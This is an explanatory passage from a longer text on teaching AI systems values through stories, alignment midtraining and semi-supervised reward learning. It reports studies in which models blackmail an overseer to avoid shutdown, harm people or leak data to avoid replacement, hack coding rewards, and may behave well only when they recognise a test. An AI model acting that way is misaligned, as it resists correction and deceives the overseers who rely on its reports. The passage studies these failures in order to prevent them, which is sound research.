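Quixote needs new stories for every task. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) instead trained a classifier of good and bad behaviour that could work across tasks. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly. Because the character's name shows whether each sentence describes good or bad behaviour, nobody has to label the sentences by hand.

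The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns and trained several networks on half of them. The best, a version of the 2018 language model BERT, classified 90.8% of the remaining sentences correctly, up from 61.4% before this training. Twenty people who did the same task got 81.8% right. The correct answer was whichever character the strip had shown, so the classifier outscored people because it had been trained on the strip, not because it had better moral judgment.

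The classifier might have learned only to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* with a standard sentiment-analysis program, which got 62% right. BERT, which was trained on a larger share of the sentences, got 94%.

Frazier and colleagues also tried the classifier on two sources unlike the strip, a 1920s book of plot ideas for writers called *Plotto* and a set of science-fiction plot summaries. In the table, a correlation of 0 means the classifier's answers are uninformative, and 1 means they are perfect.

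| Source | Extra training on that source | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | | 90.8% | 0.82 |
| *Plotto* | No | 74.1% | 0.34 |
| *Plotto* | Yes | 83.8% | 0.54 |
| Science fiction | No | 65.0% | 0.38 |
| Science fiction | Yes | 87.4% | 0.75 |

The 74.1% for *Plotto* is less impressive than it looks, because a simpler network with a correlation of only 0.06 scored 73.7%. The correlations suggest that some of what the classifier learned from the strip transfers, but without extra training they are slightly less than half as high as on the strip itself. The test was also limited to clear cases. Five people labelled each event, and the researchers discarded the events with too much disagreement, 38% of those from *Plotto* and 44% of the science-fiction ones.

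### Adding the classifier to a task reward

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the classifier to guide agents in three small text games. For each action, the classifier reads a description and gives one score for acceptable behaviour, L₊, and one for unacceptable behaviour, L₋. The researchers compared three ways of using these scores:

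- Multiply the task reward by L₊.
- Multiply the task reward by L₊ − L₋, which can turn a reward into a penalty.
- Leave the task reward alone, and multiply the agent's own preference for each action by L₊ − L₋ before it chooses. This is called policy shaping.

In the first game, the agent prepares for a match and can help its teammates along the way. An ordinary agent learned not to help, but with the first or third method, about 40% of the agent's actions were helpful or polite. In the second game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route is shorter than the peaceful one. The ordinary agent preferred the violent route. With either of the first two methods, the agent almost always took the peaceful route, while policy shaping favoured it less consistently. All the agents still earned the full task reward in both games.

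In the third game, helping people conflicts with earning the task reward. A post-office clerk earns rewards for stamping forms and loses the reward for one form each time it helps someone. Only the agent with policy shaping helped much, and it earned about 40% of the best task score. The first two methods probably failed because they multiply the task reward. If helping a customer earns no task reward, the product is zero however highly the classifier rates the action.

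These results depend on the researchers' own labels for which actions count as good. They didn't ask anyone else to judge the agents' behavior. The classifier was unreliable outside the comic strip, as shown by its confidence averaged over several descriptions of each action.

| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
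| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier barely distinguished helping teammates from annoying them, and it rated walking south as worse than shooting someone. The superhero's behavior also depended on how the actions were described. Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of each action, and with one set, the superhero mixed violent and peaceful actions instead of staying peaceful.

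### Moral judgments in adventure games

Those three games are tiny. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much larger test built from 25 commercial text adventures of the 1980s. A team spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally significant event as good or bad, with a severity from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, for example, and theft 2.

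The games' own scores were poor guides to moral conduct. In walkthroughs that experts wrote to reach the maximum score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. One game awards points for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another awards none for helping an old man.

Hendrycks and colleagues added an "artificial conscience", a language model trained to recognise immoral actions, which steers the agent's choices away from them. They report that it reduced immoral behaviour without slowing the agent's progress through the games. They used the annotations only for testing, so the agent couldn't learn from them directly.

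The conscience was a moral classifier trained on ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios labeled with moral judgments, not on stories. The study therefore supports using such a classifier alongside a task reward, but not the hypothesis that stories are good data for training one.

### Rewards from a single story

Later language models made it possible to use much less material. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Story Shaping*, derive a reward from one story, which a person or ChatGPT can write. Their program turns the story into a set of triples, such as "you, drink, coffee". As the agent plays a text game, a second program builds a similar set of triples that describes the game so far. The agent's total reward at each step is

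r′ = r + α·r_s + β·r_e.

Here r is the game's own score, r_s is a fixed amount for each new triple that also appears in the story, and r_e rewards the agent for discovering new facts about the game. The designer chooses the weights α and β. Only new triples count, so drinking coffee twice earns no more than drinking it once. The method therefore doesn't need a trajectory tree to prevent endless repetition.

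In one game, the player wakes up and has to go to work. An ordinary agent goes straight to the door, while an agent rewarded for following a story about a normal morning has breakfast first. If the story mentions coffee and the game has none, the agent only misses that part of the reward.

Unlike Quixote, this method ignores the order of events by design, so that the agent can discover which orders work. An agent that gets dressed and then showers would earn the same story reward as one that showers first, if the game allowed both. The story also adds only positive rewards. A story about an honest shopper could make paying more attractive, but it wouldn't penalise theft. If ChatGPT writes the story, the reward reflects normal behaviour as ChatGPT describes it, which may differ from the culture's norms.

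More recently, *Story Morals* (Hobson, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presented ways to extract the lessons in stories automatically with language models such as GPT-4, but did not turn them into rewards. In principle, a designer could score an agent's actions against such lessons, but would also need a way to decide which lesson applies to which action.

### Do stories convey a culture's values?

These experiments support a narrower claim than Riedl and Harrison's hypothesis. The systems succeeded with stories that people wrote to describe a typical errand or to teach children manners. None picked out the values in ordinary fiction, which presents several difficulties.

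Stories are full of wrongdoing that an agent could learn to copy. Georgia Tech, where Riedl and Harrison worked, addressed this concern in a press release that Innovation Toronto reposted as *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*. According to the release, Quixote earns rewards for acting like the protagonist, not the antagonist. But the pipeline has no step that separates good characters from bad ones. In the bank study, the protagonist is a robber, and the reward successfully trained the agent to rob the bank. In the adventure games, heroes also profit from bad behaviour. *Goofus & Gallant* avoids the problem because its characters never change sides, but few stories are so simple. A designer can test for this fault by adding stories in which a crime succeeds and checking whether the reward for that crime rises.

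Stories also favour the dramatic and leave out the obvious. Riedl concedes this, citing news reports about bank robberies, which include only what made each robbery unusual. A program that read them would never learn what all robberies have in common. He suggests three remedies. A program could infer normal behaviour from exceptions, since a story about a customer who leaves without paying implies that customers normally pay. Researchers could ask crowd workers for typical stories, as Quixote's researchers did. Or they could use children's books, which often explain ordinary events such as a visit to the doctor.

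Only the first remedy would work for existing fiction, and Quixote doesn't use it. In the pharmacy study, the reward for an event was proportional to the share of stories that mentioned it, so the most obvious steps could earn the least. If one teller in twenty mentioned paying, paying would earn 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Taking the drugs without paying would carry a penalty of 1, so the reward for paying would be only 1.5 higher than for stealing, and an agent that needed two extra steps to pay would steal instead. The agent would take shortcuts at the steps that everyone takes for granted. To find these steps in advance, a designer can look for ones that take the agent time and appear in few of the stories.

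Values differ between cultures and change over time. Frazier and colleagues used only recent strips because values change, and had to remove racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*. They acknowledge that their classifier learned American norms and reply that others can retrain it on stories from elsewhere, but Al Nahian and colleagues (2021) admit that suitable collections are uncommon. Using a language model to interpret another culture's stories may not help much. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) found that the morals models drew from stories varied much less between languages than people's did, and concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values. A reward built on these interpretations would probably seem fine to an average rater but wrong to people whose norms are further from the average, so a designer should report ratings separately for each group.

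Even within one culture, a label of "good" or "bad" leaves out a lot. In slides for an ethics workshop, Harrison (2024) listed "black and white morality" as an issue. For example, the classifier struggles with a boy who says he has broken his father's camera and apologises, because breaking the camera was bad but admitting it was good. The classifier also reads one sentence at a time, so it can't take earlier events into account.

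One response is to label the principle behind each action, such as politeness or caution. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) trained a network to choose among 13 principles for each comic. The network matched the reference label 32% of the time. People who read descriptions of the comics matched the label 14% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. In the 2025 study, which used a different list, annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Several principles often fit the same panel, so a reader who understood the story may still choose a different one from the reference label. A reward based on one "correct" principle per story would therefore penalise many reasonable interpretations.

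## Training language models on stories about good conduct

Developers of language models now use stories more directly than Quixote, which turned a story into a reward. They add stories and other documents about well-behaved AI systems to the text that a model learns to predict, usually in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

Training on stories about good conduct changes the model that reinforcement learning starts from, but it doesn't produce a reward function that can score an agent's actions. The changed starting point matters when the reward doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests, and it finds a colleague's password, which it can report or ignore. If the program passes either way, every attempt gets the same reward, and GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average, favours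 neither choice. The agent will probably do whatever its earlier training made likely, which stories can influence. Stories can therefore supplement a reward, but they don't correct one that favours bad behaviour, as this one would if using the password made the tests easier to pass.

### Documents added during pretraining

A model told to act as an AI assistant draws on what it has read about AI systems, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. The documents' formats included research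 papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and plot summaries.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives the results after SFT and DPO, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

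| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents closely matched the article questions, with about 2,800 on good behaviour for each question. The researchers wrote none for the textbook questions, yet the model improved about as much on them, so it hadn't just memorised answers. But both sets of questions had the same two-choice format and came from writing about AI safety.

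The documents about bad behaviour had a less predictable effect. After fine-tuning, the model trained on them throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. When the researchers added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the fine-tuned model behaved worse, choosing the bad action about 42% of the time. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training.

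Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of long stories, which reduced bad choices less than the short documents did. One contained classic novels, such as Huckleberry Finn, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and the other contained 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character. Novels devote many of their words to plot and scenery, and they resemble the test questions less, but the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. The fall from 45% to 9% is therefore mainly evidence for training on documents about specific dilemmas, not on fiction in general.

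### Stories about Claude

Anthropic used stories to address blackmail by its Claude models in a simulated company. In the simulation, the model learns that it is about to be shut down and discovers an affair that it could use to blackmail the person responsible. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

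Researchers generated stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then fine-tuned it on general chats. The resulting model misbehaved much less often than one that had only the fine-tuning. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

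Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. None was specifically about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. They narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm under criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

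The researchers also tested whether the gains last. They took several versions of a smaller Claude model, some trained on constitution documents, and gave them all reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, but the reward in this test encouraged the same conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

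### OpenAI's negative result

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model roughly the size of its o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on roughly 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

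On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller than in the earlier study and all three did much better. In realistic chats, the two copies trained on documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. In agent tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. Outside the two-choice questions, further reinforcement learning affected the scores more than the documents did.

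### Why the studies disagree

| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Documents | AI systems facing specific dilemmas | Constitution documents and stories | The same dilemmas |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million if added late | Up to about 350 million tokens | 340 million tokens |
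| Later training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | General SFT; harmlessness training in one test | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning, without safety training |
| Main test | Two-choice questions | Blackmail and similar scenarios | Two-choice questions, chats and agent tasks |
| Result | 45% to 9% | 65% to 19% | Gain on the two-choice questions, but no reliable gain elsewhere |

The results conflict mainly on whether the benefit extends to a wide range of situations. OpenAI reproduced the effect on two-choice questions. In its blackmail test, the copy trained on good behaviour did better than the copy trained on bad behaviour, and both did substantially better than the copy trained on neither.

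The similarity between the documents and the tests probably explains part of this. OpenAI gave the same three copies several tests, and the differences between the copies shrank as the tests became less similar to the documents. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's stories weren't about blackmail either.

OpenAI and Tice and colleagues used the same collection of documents, so the type of document can't explain why their results differ. It might explain why OpenAI's results differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic's documents covered many parts of the constitution and often discussed the reasons for it, while the other collection repeatedly showed an AI making one choice. None of the three studies trained the same model on both collections.

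The amount of text seems a weaker explanation, because Anthropic saw a clear effect from 14 million tokens of stories, far fewer than the 340 million OpenAI used. But OpenAI acknowledges that this may not have been enough, and the same amount of text may have less effect on a larger model or when heavier reinforcement learning follows.

It is harder to tell when the documents should be added. Tice and colleagues found that adding them in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, without a system prompt, the model given the documents late chose the bad action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model given them throughout and 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. But they did no reinforcement learning, and the effect of adding the documents early might still survive that better.

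Another possible cause is that OpenAI's experiment included no safety training. The base models in *Alignment Pretraining* improved on two-choice questions before any fine-tuning, so safety training isn't necessary for that effect. But the documents may affect behaviour in more complex tasks only if the model also receives safety training. A laboratory could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on each collection, then giving safety training to only half the copies.

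### Learning the reasons for an action

Studies that combine documents with demonstrations support the idea that neither is enough alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a model specification, a developer's written account of how its model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of that behaviour.

In a small experiment, the documents determined how a model generalised from examples that fitted two explanations. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options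 in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

Li and colleagues then tested agents that could harm people or leak data to avoid being replaced. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
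| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents alone did much less than the combination. The benefit depended on how many examples followed. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero with or without the documents, so the test could no longer detect a difference.

Including reasons in the specification also helped. When the specification only listed rules, Qwen2.5 misused its own policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the original rules reduced it to 2%.

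Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned Claude on examples without stories. They first used about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a tempting chance to misbehave and didn't take it. Although these closely resembled the test, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every transcript, but it explained why more often. After training on these responses, the rate of bad behaviour fell to about 3%.

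An even less similar dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well or better. With 3 million tokens of this advice, the rate fell to about 1%. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. That step may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues think stories also help by giving reasons, since a narrator can describe how a character reaches a decision.

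### Later tests

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team described an attempt to adapt these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on documents about Gemini's good qualities improved most, but not all, of the safety measures, and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. The team needed many weeks to get any positive result, and several early attempts badly damaged the model's other abilities. The early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

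Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions where the method fails, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. In their main test, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained the model on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, which supports the finding from the cheese experiment.

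The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the cheapest crew was right and the charter's choice was wrong. The other 8,028 examples fitted either approach, so only these 164 favoured one over the other. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens about it. A reward that occasionally favours bad conduct might have a similar effect, although this test used supervised fine-tuning rather than a reward.

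In a separate experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced SFT with reinforcement learning, using examples in which both approaches were still correct. The documents increased charter-following by 34% with SFT but by only 8% with reinforcement learning when the model didn't reason before answering. This is evidence that a reward can change a model's earlier tendencies even when it doesn't distinguish between them.

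In *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), training on documents also did little to prevent side effects of a bad reward. A model that learns to cheat on coding tests can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers tried to prevent this by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 200 million tokens that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning on tests it could cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider bad behaviour. The documents were meant to change how the model understood cheating, not to discourage it, so the result doesn't directly test stories about good conduct.

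In both of these studies, models kept endorsing what they had read while acting against it, whereas Kutasov and colleagues had found that models with better answers about the constitution also blackmailed less. A model that describes good conduct well may therefore still behave badly, so developers need to test its behaviour separately.

### Who writes the stories and the tests

The strongest result for stories comes from Anthropic, which tested its own models with its own data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that details of Anthropic's training may matter in ways they haven't documented. Baines and colleagues, who are independent researchers, worked from public descriptions and expect that leading companies have better methods, so the failures they report may not apply to those companies' models.

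A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI points out that training on documents full of AI safety scenarios could make this more likely, which would lower the measured rate of bad behaviour without making the model safer in use. Anthropic used models pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it, but they might still have noticed that the situation looked artificial. A developer could check for this by making the test scenarios more realistic and seeing whether the improvement remains.

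Synthetic stories also reflect the choices of the people who commission them. Anthropic included the specification in the prompt for its first stories and asked for an AI character that embodied it. In its later process, Claude rewrote documents to fit the constitution better and filtered out those that didn't fit. Such stories can help a model learn the constitution's values, but they provide little independent evidence about whether those values are right, so they don't test Riedl and Harrison's hypothesis about learning a culture's values from its stories.

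The generating process can also introduce unintended habits. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and created chats in which it did so. Each chat was reasonable, but together they trained the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team also found many midtraining documents in which a character criticised something Gemini had done and then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. The team now uses a language model to search each collection for repeated patterns before training.

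## Extending a few reward labels to unlabelled data

Semi-supervised reward learning extends a few careful judgments to the many attempts that nobody has judged. Researchers use the name for at least three situations:

- The agent acts in one environment but sees its reward on only some episodes, as when a cleaning robot's owner inspects the flat one evening in twenty.
- The agent sees its reward in some environments but not in others, as when a self-driving car gets scores on a test track but not on city streets.
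- The designer has a large set of recordings, labels only some of them with rewards, and wants to fit a reward model to the whole set.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses agents that receive rewards only occasionally. For example, a cleaning robot might be rewarded only when its owner inspects its work, on about one evening in 20. The robot has to do well every evening, but if it learned only from inspected evenings, it would need about 20,000 evenings to collect 1,000 rewards. It can learn faster by finding clues that predict the owner's verdict, such as visible dirt, and using them on the other evenings. The inspections should also be unpredictable. If the owner inspected only on Fridays, a robot that knew the day could earn full marks by cleaning only on Fridays.

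### Reward in only some environments

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every environment has the same reward function but that the agent can observe it in only a few of them. These could be environments where the designers trust the sensors, like the safe lab states in the corrupt-reward model.

The obvious approach is to fit a network to the rewards from the test track and use its predictions in the city. But the network has seen only the track, so it may be wrong about the city. Finn and colleagues instead treat the agent's own behaviour on the track as a set of demonstrations and apply IRL. Their method, semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G), works like this:

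1. Train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning in the labelled environments.
2. Record trajectories from this policy. These are the demonstrations.
3. Run a second policy in the unlabelled environments and record what it does.
4. Adjust a learned reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible under the maximum-entropy model, using all the recorded trajectories to estimate what else the agent could have done.
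5. Improve the second policy on the learned reward, and go back to step 3.

This is guided cost learning with the agent as its own expert. (Semi-supervised IRL, which mixes expert and non-expert demonstrations, is a different problem.)

Finn and colleagues tested S3G in simulations where the unlabelled environments were harder than the labelled ones. For example, a cheetah-like robot received rewards while learning to jump a 0.2-metre wall, then had to learn to jump a 0.5-metre wall without any. The table shows success rates across a wide range of settings.

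| Task | Labelled environments only | Network fitted to rewards | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Moving an arm of varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In another task, where the arm saw its target only in a camera image, S3G raised success from 69% to 92%.

S3G beat training on the true reward in two of the three tasks in the table, even though its learned reward can't be more accurate than the true one. Finn and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave the agent more guidance on the way to the goal. In the obstacle task, an agent with the true reward everywhere did worse than one that trained only on the low obstacle, so the training algorithm itself probably worked poorly there. The comparison therefore depends on how easy each reward is to learn from as well as how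 accurate it is.

S3G also copies any fault in the first policy. If the car learned to cheat on the test track, S3G would treat the cheating as a demonstration and infer a reward that explains it.

### Reward labels on part of a dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recordings and does not act in the environment until training is over. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, start with recordings that mostly lack rewards, and proceed in three steps:

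1. Train a network on labelled and unlabelled recordings to predict the reward from camera images.
2. Use the network to give a reward to every frame of every recording.
3. Train a policy on the recordings with these rewards.

The experiments used about 8,000 recordings of a simulated robot arm for each of four tasks, such as putting an object into a box. The true reward is 1 when the task is solved and 0 otherwise. The experiments compared episode labels, which mark a whole recording as successful, with frame labels, which give the reward at every moment. Episode labels are quicker to collect but don't show when the task was solved.

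### Treating unlabelled data as failures

To recognise success, the network also needs examples of failure, but a set of labelled successes contains few. The simplest fix is to give every unlabelled frame a reward of 0, although some of those frames show successes.

Suppose a designer has 100 labelled frames, all successes, and 900 unlabelled frames, of which 270 are also successes. The network can't distinguish a labelled success from an unlabelled one from the frame alone, so it learns the average of their labels.

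| Frames | Labelled 1 | Treated as 0 | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 270 | 100/370 = 0.27 |
| Failures | 0 | 630 | 0 |

The network values a success at 0.27 instead of 1, but it still ranks successes above failures. An agent that cares only about this reward would still try to succeed. (Konyushkova and colleagues give the labelled and unlabelled sets equal weight whatever their sizes. In this example, that would raise the value of a success to 1/1.3, or 0.77.)

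The ranking holds only if the labelled successes resemble the unlabelled ones. Suppose that the arm reached the object from the left in all 100 labelled frames, but from the right in 200 of the 270 unlabelled successes. A success from the left then scores 100/170, or 0.59, but a success from the right scores 0, the same as a failure. If the network also associates the arm's position with success, it could rank a failure on the left above a success on the right.

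Konyushkova and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their labelled recordings at random from the successful ones. The problem could still arise if a person picked out the neatest demonstrations instead.

In their tests, zero-labelling depended on a network that could generalise. When they gave the 0s and 1s directly to the agent without training a reward model, the agent did well at putting an object into a box but worse than behaviour cloning at inserting and sliding. Behaviour cloning scored between a third and two-thirds as much as an agent trained on the true reward.

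Combining frame labels with zero-labelling worked much better. With frame labels for only 16 to 47 recordings per task, and zeros for everything unlabelled, agents performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward. With the same frame labels but no unlabelled data, some agents did no better than behaviour cloning. Having up to eight times as many frame labels made little difference when the network also used the unlabelled recordings.

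### Correcting for hidden successes

Valuing success at 0.27 can discourage an agent from completing the task when the reward has other terms. If the reward subtracts 0.5 for the energy the task uses, completing it earns a total of 0.5 when success is valued at 1, but −0.23 when success is valued at 0.27, which is worse than doing nothing.

Positive-unlabelled learning tries to recover the true value from data in which the only labels are successes. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto described a simple version in 2008. If every success is equally likely to have a label, then

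P(labelled | frame) = c × P(success | frame),

where c is the proportion of successes that have labels. In the original example, c is 100/370. The designer can estimate it without knowing the number of hidden successes, by averaging the network's output over some labelled successes that it did not train on. Dividing the network's output by c then turns 0.27 back into 1.

Another version corrects the training loss instead. Let π be the proportion of successes among the unlabelled frames. The loss is

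π·E_L[−log R] + E_U[−log(1 − R)] − π·E_L[−log(1 − R)],

where R is the predicted reward, E_L is an average over the labelled successes and E_U is an average over the unlabelled frames. The middle term treats every unlabelled frame as a failure. The last term removes the part of that penalty due to hidden successes, using the labelled ones as stand-ins.

The designer has to supply π. If the true value is 0.3 and the designer guesses 0.2, the correction is too weak and the network gives a success a value of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If the guess is 0.4, the correction is too strong, and the loss can fall without limit as the network becomes more certain about successes. Practical versions prevent this by setting a minimum for the estimated loss on failures. The designer can estimate π by labelling 100 randomly chosen frames, which would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points in this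 example.

Both versions still require the labelled successes to resemble the unlabelled ones. If all the labelled successes come from the left, no choice of c or π will show that success is possible from the right.

### Pseudo-labels

Another approach is to have a model predict the missing labels and then train on these predictions, called pseudo-labels. Konyushkova and colleagues used pseudo-labels to improve rewards obtained from episode labels alone.

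They first had to deal with the early part of each successful recording, when the arm has not yet done anything useful. Zero-labelling methods often count every frame of a successful recording as a success. Konyushkova and colleagues instead gave frames before a chosen time a reward of 0 and later frames a reward of 1. They then refined these rough labels:

1. Split the recordings at random into two halves, A and B.
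2. Train one reward model on each half.
3. Use the model from A to score the frames in B, and the model from B to score the frames in A.
4. Train new models on these scores, and repeat.

The split ensures that a model labels only recordings it wasn't trained on, so it has to rely on what successful frames generally look like and can't repeat labels it has memorised.

This method was among the best in all four tasks and in several cases came close to training on the true reward. The refinement mainly helped models with poorly chosen settings and changed the best results little. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that frame labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful recordings, but could make up for having only 20 to 50.

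The researchers used more labels than these numbers include, because they also labelled the frames of between 59 and 101 further recordings per task to choose among their reward models. For the insertion task, they labelled 101 recordings to choose a model that might have been trained on only 16. They couldn't just pick the most accurate model, because most frames are failures. If 5% of frames are successes, a model that always predicts failure is right 95% of the time.

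They also found that their agents could tolerate quite inaccurate rewards, but this depended on the learning algorithm. Their main algorithm stays close to the recorded actions and uses the reward only to determine which of them to copy more. Another algorithm, D4PG, learned something in all four tasks from the true reward but failed completely with the same learned reward. A learned reward that works with an algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions may therefore fail with one that optimises the reward more freely.

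### Asking for the most useful labels

If someone is available to answer questions, the designer can choose which cases to label. A common rule is to ask about the cases where the reward model is least certain. If the model gives a frame a 50% chance of being a success, the answer provides one bit of information, compared with an average of only 0.08 bits if the model gives a 99% chance and its probabilities are accurate.

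Another rule is to train several reward models and ask for labels on the cases where the models disagree. Paul Christiano and colleagues used this rule in 2017 to choose which pairs of short video clips people should compare. They found that the rule sometimes produced worse agents than choosing pairs at random.

These rules miss mistakes that the models make confidently. Overrated cases are the most dangerous, because the agent will seek them out, so it makes sense to label some of the cases with the highest predicted reward among those the agent currently reaches. That would probably have exposed the error in the boat's lagoon. But it wouldn't reveal the undervalued successes from the right, which the network confidently scores as 0. The designer has to label some cases at random to find those.

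### Majority votes as rewards

Developers who train language models to reason often have many problems but few checked answers. They can use the unchecked problems by having the model answer each one several times, taking the most common answer as a pseudo-label, and giving a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches it. Researchers have also rewarded confidence more directly, for example by favouring answers whose words had a high probability under the model.

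Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model makes 15 independent attempts. The chance that the majority is right depends on how often a single attempt is right.

| Single attempt right | Majority of 15 right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 95% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 30% | 5% |

The pseudo-label is therefore more reliable than a single attempt if the model is right 60% of the time, but less reliable if it is right 40% of the time. In a typical case at 40%, 9 of 15 attempts are wrong. The wrong attempts get a reward of 1 and the 6 right ones get 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of +0.82 and −1.22. Training makes the wrong answer more common, so the next majority is even more likely to be wrong.

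More attempts don't help the second model. With 101 attempts instead of 15, its majority would be right about 2% of the time, compared with 98% for the first model. Voting works better when there are many possible answers and the model's mistakes are scattered among them. If a model gives the right number 40% of the time and a different wrong number each time it errs, its most common answer will nearly always be right. Voting therefore suits problems with numerical answers better than yes-or-no questions, unless the model keeps making the same mistake.

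### Deciding which votes to trust

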